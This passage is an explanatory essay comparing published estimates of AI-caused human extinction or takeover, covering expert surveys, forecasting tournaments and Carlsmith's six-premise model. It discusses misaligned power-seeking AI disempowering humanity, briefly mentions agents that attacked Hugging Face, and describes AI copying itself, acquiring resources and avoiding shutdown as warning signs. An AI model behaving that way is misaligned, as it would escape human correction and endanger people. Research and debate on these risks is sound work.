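Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on machine learning, accepted Hubinger's figure in a BBC interview on 9 September. Asked whether he believed the chance was above 10% within a decade, he answered that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", according to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'* (2026). NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?* adds that he thought it would be very foolish to assume the risk was as low as 1%, and that nobody knows how to make a sensible estimate. In October he told the Guardian that the chance was 10–20% over the coming decades, according to Ifeng's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026).

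Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI much higher, at about 50% (*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, 2026). He chose a rough figure near even odds because several basic debates about AI safety remain open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. In Reed's summary of an interview, Irving accepts that the companies' alignment plans might work, but notes that all the evidence comes from models still below human level in important ways.

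The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman, who thinks fears of extinction are widely exaggerated, collected several of the autumn's estimates in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). One, reportedly from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, is 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes two older figures, from Amodei and Yoshua Bengio, for outcomes that are catastrophic but not necessarily fatal to everyone.

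The figure of about 98% sometimes attributed to Yudkowsky and Soares comes from another defender of the argument in their book, who said they couldn't speak for the pair. It applies only if someone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. The same person was less than 98% sure that anyone would build it in the next five years.

| Who | Figure | Event | Time limit | Condition |
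|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% is "not unreasonable" | AI kills all humans | A decade | None stated |
| Hinton, October 2026 | 10–20% | Human extinction | Coming decades | None stated |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | A decade | None stated |
| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None stated | None stated |
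| Williams, September 2026 | 70% (reported) | Human extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| MIRI's leadership | Above 90% | Human extinction | None stated | Governments don't intervene |
| A defender of the book | About 98% | AI kills everyone | None stated | Someone builds superintelligence with methods like today's |
| Amodei | 10–25% | Something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation | None stated | None stated |
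| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | None stated | None stated |
| Median superforecaster, 2022 | 0.38% | Human extinction caused by AI | 2100 | None stated |

Some of these estimates are closer than they look. Someone who accepts the conditional 98% but sees only a 12% chance that anyone builds superintelligence within ten years would put the risk for the decade at no more than about 12%, close to Hubinger's figure. It matters just as much whether an estimate is for takeover or extinction. One safety researcher puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. If a quarter of takeovers ended in extinction, as Ryan Greenblatt guesses, the chance of extinction from such a takeover would be about 9%.

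Huang objects that Hinton's number isn't based on science or research. Hinton replied, in Ifeng's account, that he isn't predicting anything and only wants people to know that something extremely serious could happen. He compared the situation to a car with a 10% chance of rolling over, which nobody would get into. For that purpose, the estimate only needs to be roughly right, and the difference between 10% and 20% hardly matters. But Huang is right that Hinton hasn't shown how he arrived at either number.

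### What AI researchers answer

The best-known survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues questioned 2,778 researchers who had recently published at leading AI venues. They randomly assigned respondents different versions of the main question. In one version, they asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered that version gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

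The mean is three times the median because a minority gave very high answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, finds that the middle 90% of the answers ran from 0% to 70%. In the survey, 68% thought that AI able to do every task better than people was more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

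Critics have suggested that worried researchers were more likely to take part in the survey. AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that the invitation didn't mention risk, that 15% of the people contacted took part, and that about 95% of those who started finished. The median answer was also 5% among researchers who had given the subject little or no thought. Activists are therefore unlikely to have produced the result, but many respondents were guessing about something they had barely considered.

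Another version of the question asked about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median answer was higher, at 10%. Losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause these outcomes, so they can't be more likely to happen that way than to result from AI in general. Different people answered the two versions, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. The more specific description probably made the danger easier to imagine.

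The format of the answer can matter even more. In a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, members of the public gave a median probability of 5% for human extinction from any cause by 2100 when they answered in percentages. The median was 1 in 15 million when respondents answered in odds and saw examples of rare events. Few people have a settled probability for events like these. AI researchers are more used to numbers than most people, but they also answered in percentages.

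The result also depends on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put almost the same question to people at a Harvard University event before it began, and their mean answer was 50.5%. At a February 2026 gathering of people who work on existential risk, 59 attendees gave a median of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause before 2100. Both groups had chosen to attend an event about the danger.

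People still cite the 2023 survey, sometimes inaccurately. Aaron Scher of MIRI told the broadcaster TVW that the median researcher sees about a 10% chance that AI "kills us all". Most versions of the question had a median of 5%, and the versions with medians of 5% or 10% all counted severe disempowerment as well as death.

Kauk asked 241 language models the same question in November 2026. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the risk because they were trained on overlapping text that probably includes the human surveys. Of their explanations, 18% referred to surveys, experts or forecasters.

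### What forecasters answer

Researchers who publish on AI aren't necessarily good at predicting events. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a forecasting tournament that included 80 experts and 89 "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on questions that were settled within a few years. The participants debated each other's reasoning for months and could revise their answers. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%. For an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 2.1% and 12%.

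Those forecasts predate ChatGPT, and the participants have since done badly on questions about AI progress. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. On average, the superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. But the institute found no clear relationship between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on extinction, so underestimating progress doesn't prove that they underestimated the danger.

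The Forecasting Research Institute's newest figures come from a panel it surveyed in May and June 2026. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for separate forecasts of an AI catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years, one for a world where AI remains a capable assistant and one for a world where it matches or surpasses the best humans by 2030. The table gives the median expert's answers.

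| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are for mass death, so the same experts' figures for extinction should be lower, but they leave out a takeover in which nearly everyone survives. The risk estimates also depend strongly on how capable AI becomes. Two experts who agreed with every number in the table could still give overall forecasts near 2% and near 10% if one was almost sure of slow progress and the other of rapid progress.

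### Carlsmith's six factors

Joe Carlsmith tried to make the reasoning behind such a number visible. In 2021 he gave each of his six premises a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true, and multiplied them:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051.

The result is about a 5% chance that misaligned, power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070. The last column of the table shows what the total would have been if he had been certain of that premise and left the others unchanged.

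| Premise | Probability | Product so far | Total if this premise were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powerful, agentic AI becomes possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 7.9% |
| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% | 6.4% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive | 40% | 20.8% | 12.8% |
| Some misaligned systems seek power in high-impact ways | 65% | 13.5% | 7.9% |
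| The problem grows until humanity is fully disempowered | 40% | 5.4% | 12.8% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 5.4% |

Modest changes to every factor have a large combined effect. If each is ten percentage points higher, with the last capped at 100%, the overall estimate is 12.7%. If each is ten points lower, it is 1.6%. Hardly anyone can say whether a premise like the fifth deserves 30%, 40% or 50%, so the method can't distinguish a 2% risk from a 12% risk. Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% the following year.

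He also asked other researchers to review his report and give their own estimates. Thorstad's total was 0.00002%, while Soares's was above 77%. If each of the six premises were equally likely, those totals would imply a probability of about 8% per premise for Thorstad and about 96% for Soares. Writing out the premises shows where two people disagree, but it doesn't bring their estimates closer.

### Whether multiplication makes the answer too low

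In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination. Silver reasoned that a 50% chance at each stage would give Trump about a 2% chance overall, but Trump won. Yudkowsky uses this example to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, which is making almost any event look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages.

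Multiplying the probabilities is correct if each one takes full account of the earlier steps, but people often fail to do this. A candidate who has survived two hurdles is probably stronger than expected and has a better chance at the third. If Trump's chances had been 50%, 70% and 80% at the first three hurdles and 90% at each of the others, the product would have been about 20%, ten times as high. People are also reluctant to give any step a probability close to 100%, and they may forget that the event could happen without one of the steps.

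People estimating the probability of Carlsmith's fifth premise could make the first of these mistakes. The premise assumes that companies have already deployed misaligned systems and that some of those systems have sought power in damaging ways. If that has happened, people are probably worse than expected at noticing and correcting such problems. Someone who judged people's ability to respond by today's standards would give the premise too low a probability.

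The same method can make catastrophe look almost certain. Soares argues that many things must go right for humanity to survive, such as solving alignment in time and getting every leading developer to use the solution. If survival needed six such successes, each with a 60% chance, humanity's chance of surviving would be less than 5%. So the method tends to lower the probability of whichever outcome the forecaster divides into steps.

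A single vivid argument can push an estimate up instead. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break in relations is at least as likely as a break and an invasion together. The invasion provided a reason for the break, which made the break easier to imagine. The AI researchers who gave a higher median for loss of control may have made a similar mistake.

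A forecaster can check for both errors by estimating the risk directly, then from the steps that would lead to catastrophe, and then from the steps that would lead to survival. If the three estimates of the risk are 40%, 5% and 95%, at least two are wrong, and the forecaster should find out which steps explain the gap before quoting any of them.

### Extreme confidence without a track record

Weather forecasters can check whether it rains on 70% of the days for which they predicted a 70% chance. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction that way. No superintelligence has been built, so there are no trials to count. Showing statistically that a new kind of system has less than a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe would take about 300 trials without one, and showing that the chance is above 98% would take about 150 catastrophes in a row.

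Forecasters do have track records on nearer-term questions. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that participants in its 2025 survey, taken together, were about right on AI benchmarks but underestimated revenue growth and overestimated public attention to AI. Such records are useful for judging forecasts of what AI will be able to do next year, but much less useful for judging forecasts of whether a superintelligence would let people live.

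Without a record of past cases, extreme confidence has to come from an argument, and the argument may contain a mistake. Suppose one person's argument implies a 98% risk and another's implies 0.1%. Each allows a 10% chance that their reasoning is badly wrong, and would put the risk at 20% if it were. The first person's estimate falls to about 90%, and the second's rises to about 2.1%, more than 20 times what it was. An estimate far below 1% therefore requires great confidence that no important consideration is missing. The 20% is invented too, so the calculation gives a reason to avoid the extremes but doesn't show that a middling figure is correct.

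Current evidence is not strong enough to justify a very high or a very low estimate. A very high one would be reasonable if every plausible way of building superintelligence with present methods led to the same kind of goal, and people had no realistic way to correct it. A very low one would be reasonable if something well understood blocked the argument, such as a physical limit on what AI can do or an alignment method sure to keep working as systems became more capable. A very low estimate is easier to justify for the next year or two, because present models still lack many of the abilities a takeover would require.

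The philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times that predictions are guesses influenced by people's desires. In her book *Prophecy* she argues that forecasts of AI catastrophe are "all over the place because we are clueless", though she suspects that the superforecasters are closer to the truth. But if nobody has a reliable method, the low forecasts are as poorly supported as the high ones. AI Impacts agrees that its respondents' answers aren't a reliable guide to the future, but argues that any decision to rush or regulate a technology depends on someone's guess about it.

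### Which premises divide people most

The first two of Carlsmith's six factors concern whether anyone will be able and willing to build powerful AI by 2070. The other four multiply to about 10%, which is roughly his 2021 estimate of the risk if people do build such systems. MIRI's leadership puts the risk above 90% under a similar condition, so the two estimates differ about ninefold even apart from any disagreement about dates.

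Most of that gap comes from two factors. The third is about how hard it is to give AI the goals people intend, and the fifth is about whether people can correct or contain systems that have gone wrong before the damage becomes permanent. If either were certain, Carlsmith's total would be 2.5 times as high, and if both were, it would rise from 5% to 32%.

Another sceptic, Klainerman, doubts that AI can improve itself without continuing human help. He argues that great scientific advances come from inventing new concepts, and that present systems pursue objectives people give them. He compares the problem to creating life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the parts but can't get them to sustain one another. His argument is a reason to expect superintelligence later or not at all, but it doesn't show that a superintelligence would be safe if someone built it. It is also an incomplete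 reason to expect a delay, because AI already speeds up AI research under human direction.

Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their definition of intelligence, which covers both predicting the world and steering it. This objection is fair, since an economist can understand a market without directing it. But the review also claims that language models don't optimise towards goals and that engineers add the goal-seeking parts using ordinary, interpretable software. That claim no longer holds, because the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face learned much of their persistence in training. The review's better argument is that markets, governments and ecosystems would respond unpredictably to a superintelligence's actions, which is a reason to doubt that it could take control, whatever its goals were.

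In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could reduce such differences by bringing together 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks. Neither group moved much towards the other. At the end, the median probability given for an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 was 20% in the concerned group and 0.12% among the sceptics. The sceptics' starting point was that the world usually changes slowly and that extinction would be extraordinary. The concerned group thought that creating something more intelligent than people was already a good reason to expect trouble.

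The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. When the institute asked about the next thousand years, and counted large falls in population or well-being as well as extinction, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the concerned group's was 40%. Many sceptics evidently accepted that AI might go very badly for humanity but expected this to take longer or to stop short of extinction. So the two groups disagreed partly about how fast change would happen and how much time people would have to respond.

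The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the most informative was an independent evaluator concluding that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning whether this had happened would, on average, have closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the two groups. METR's 2026 finding that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment falls short of that conclusion.
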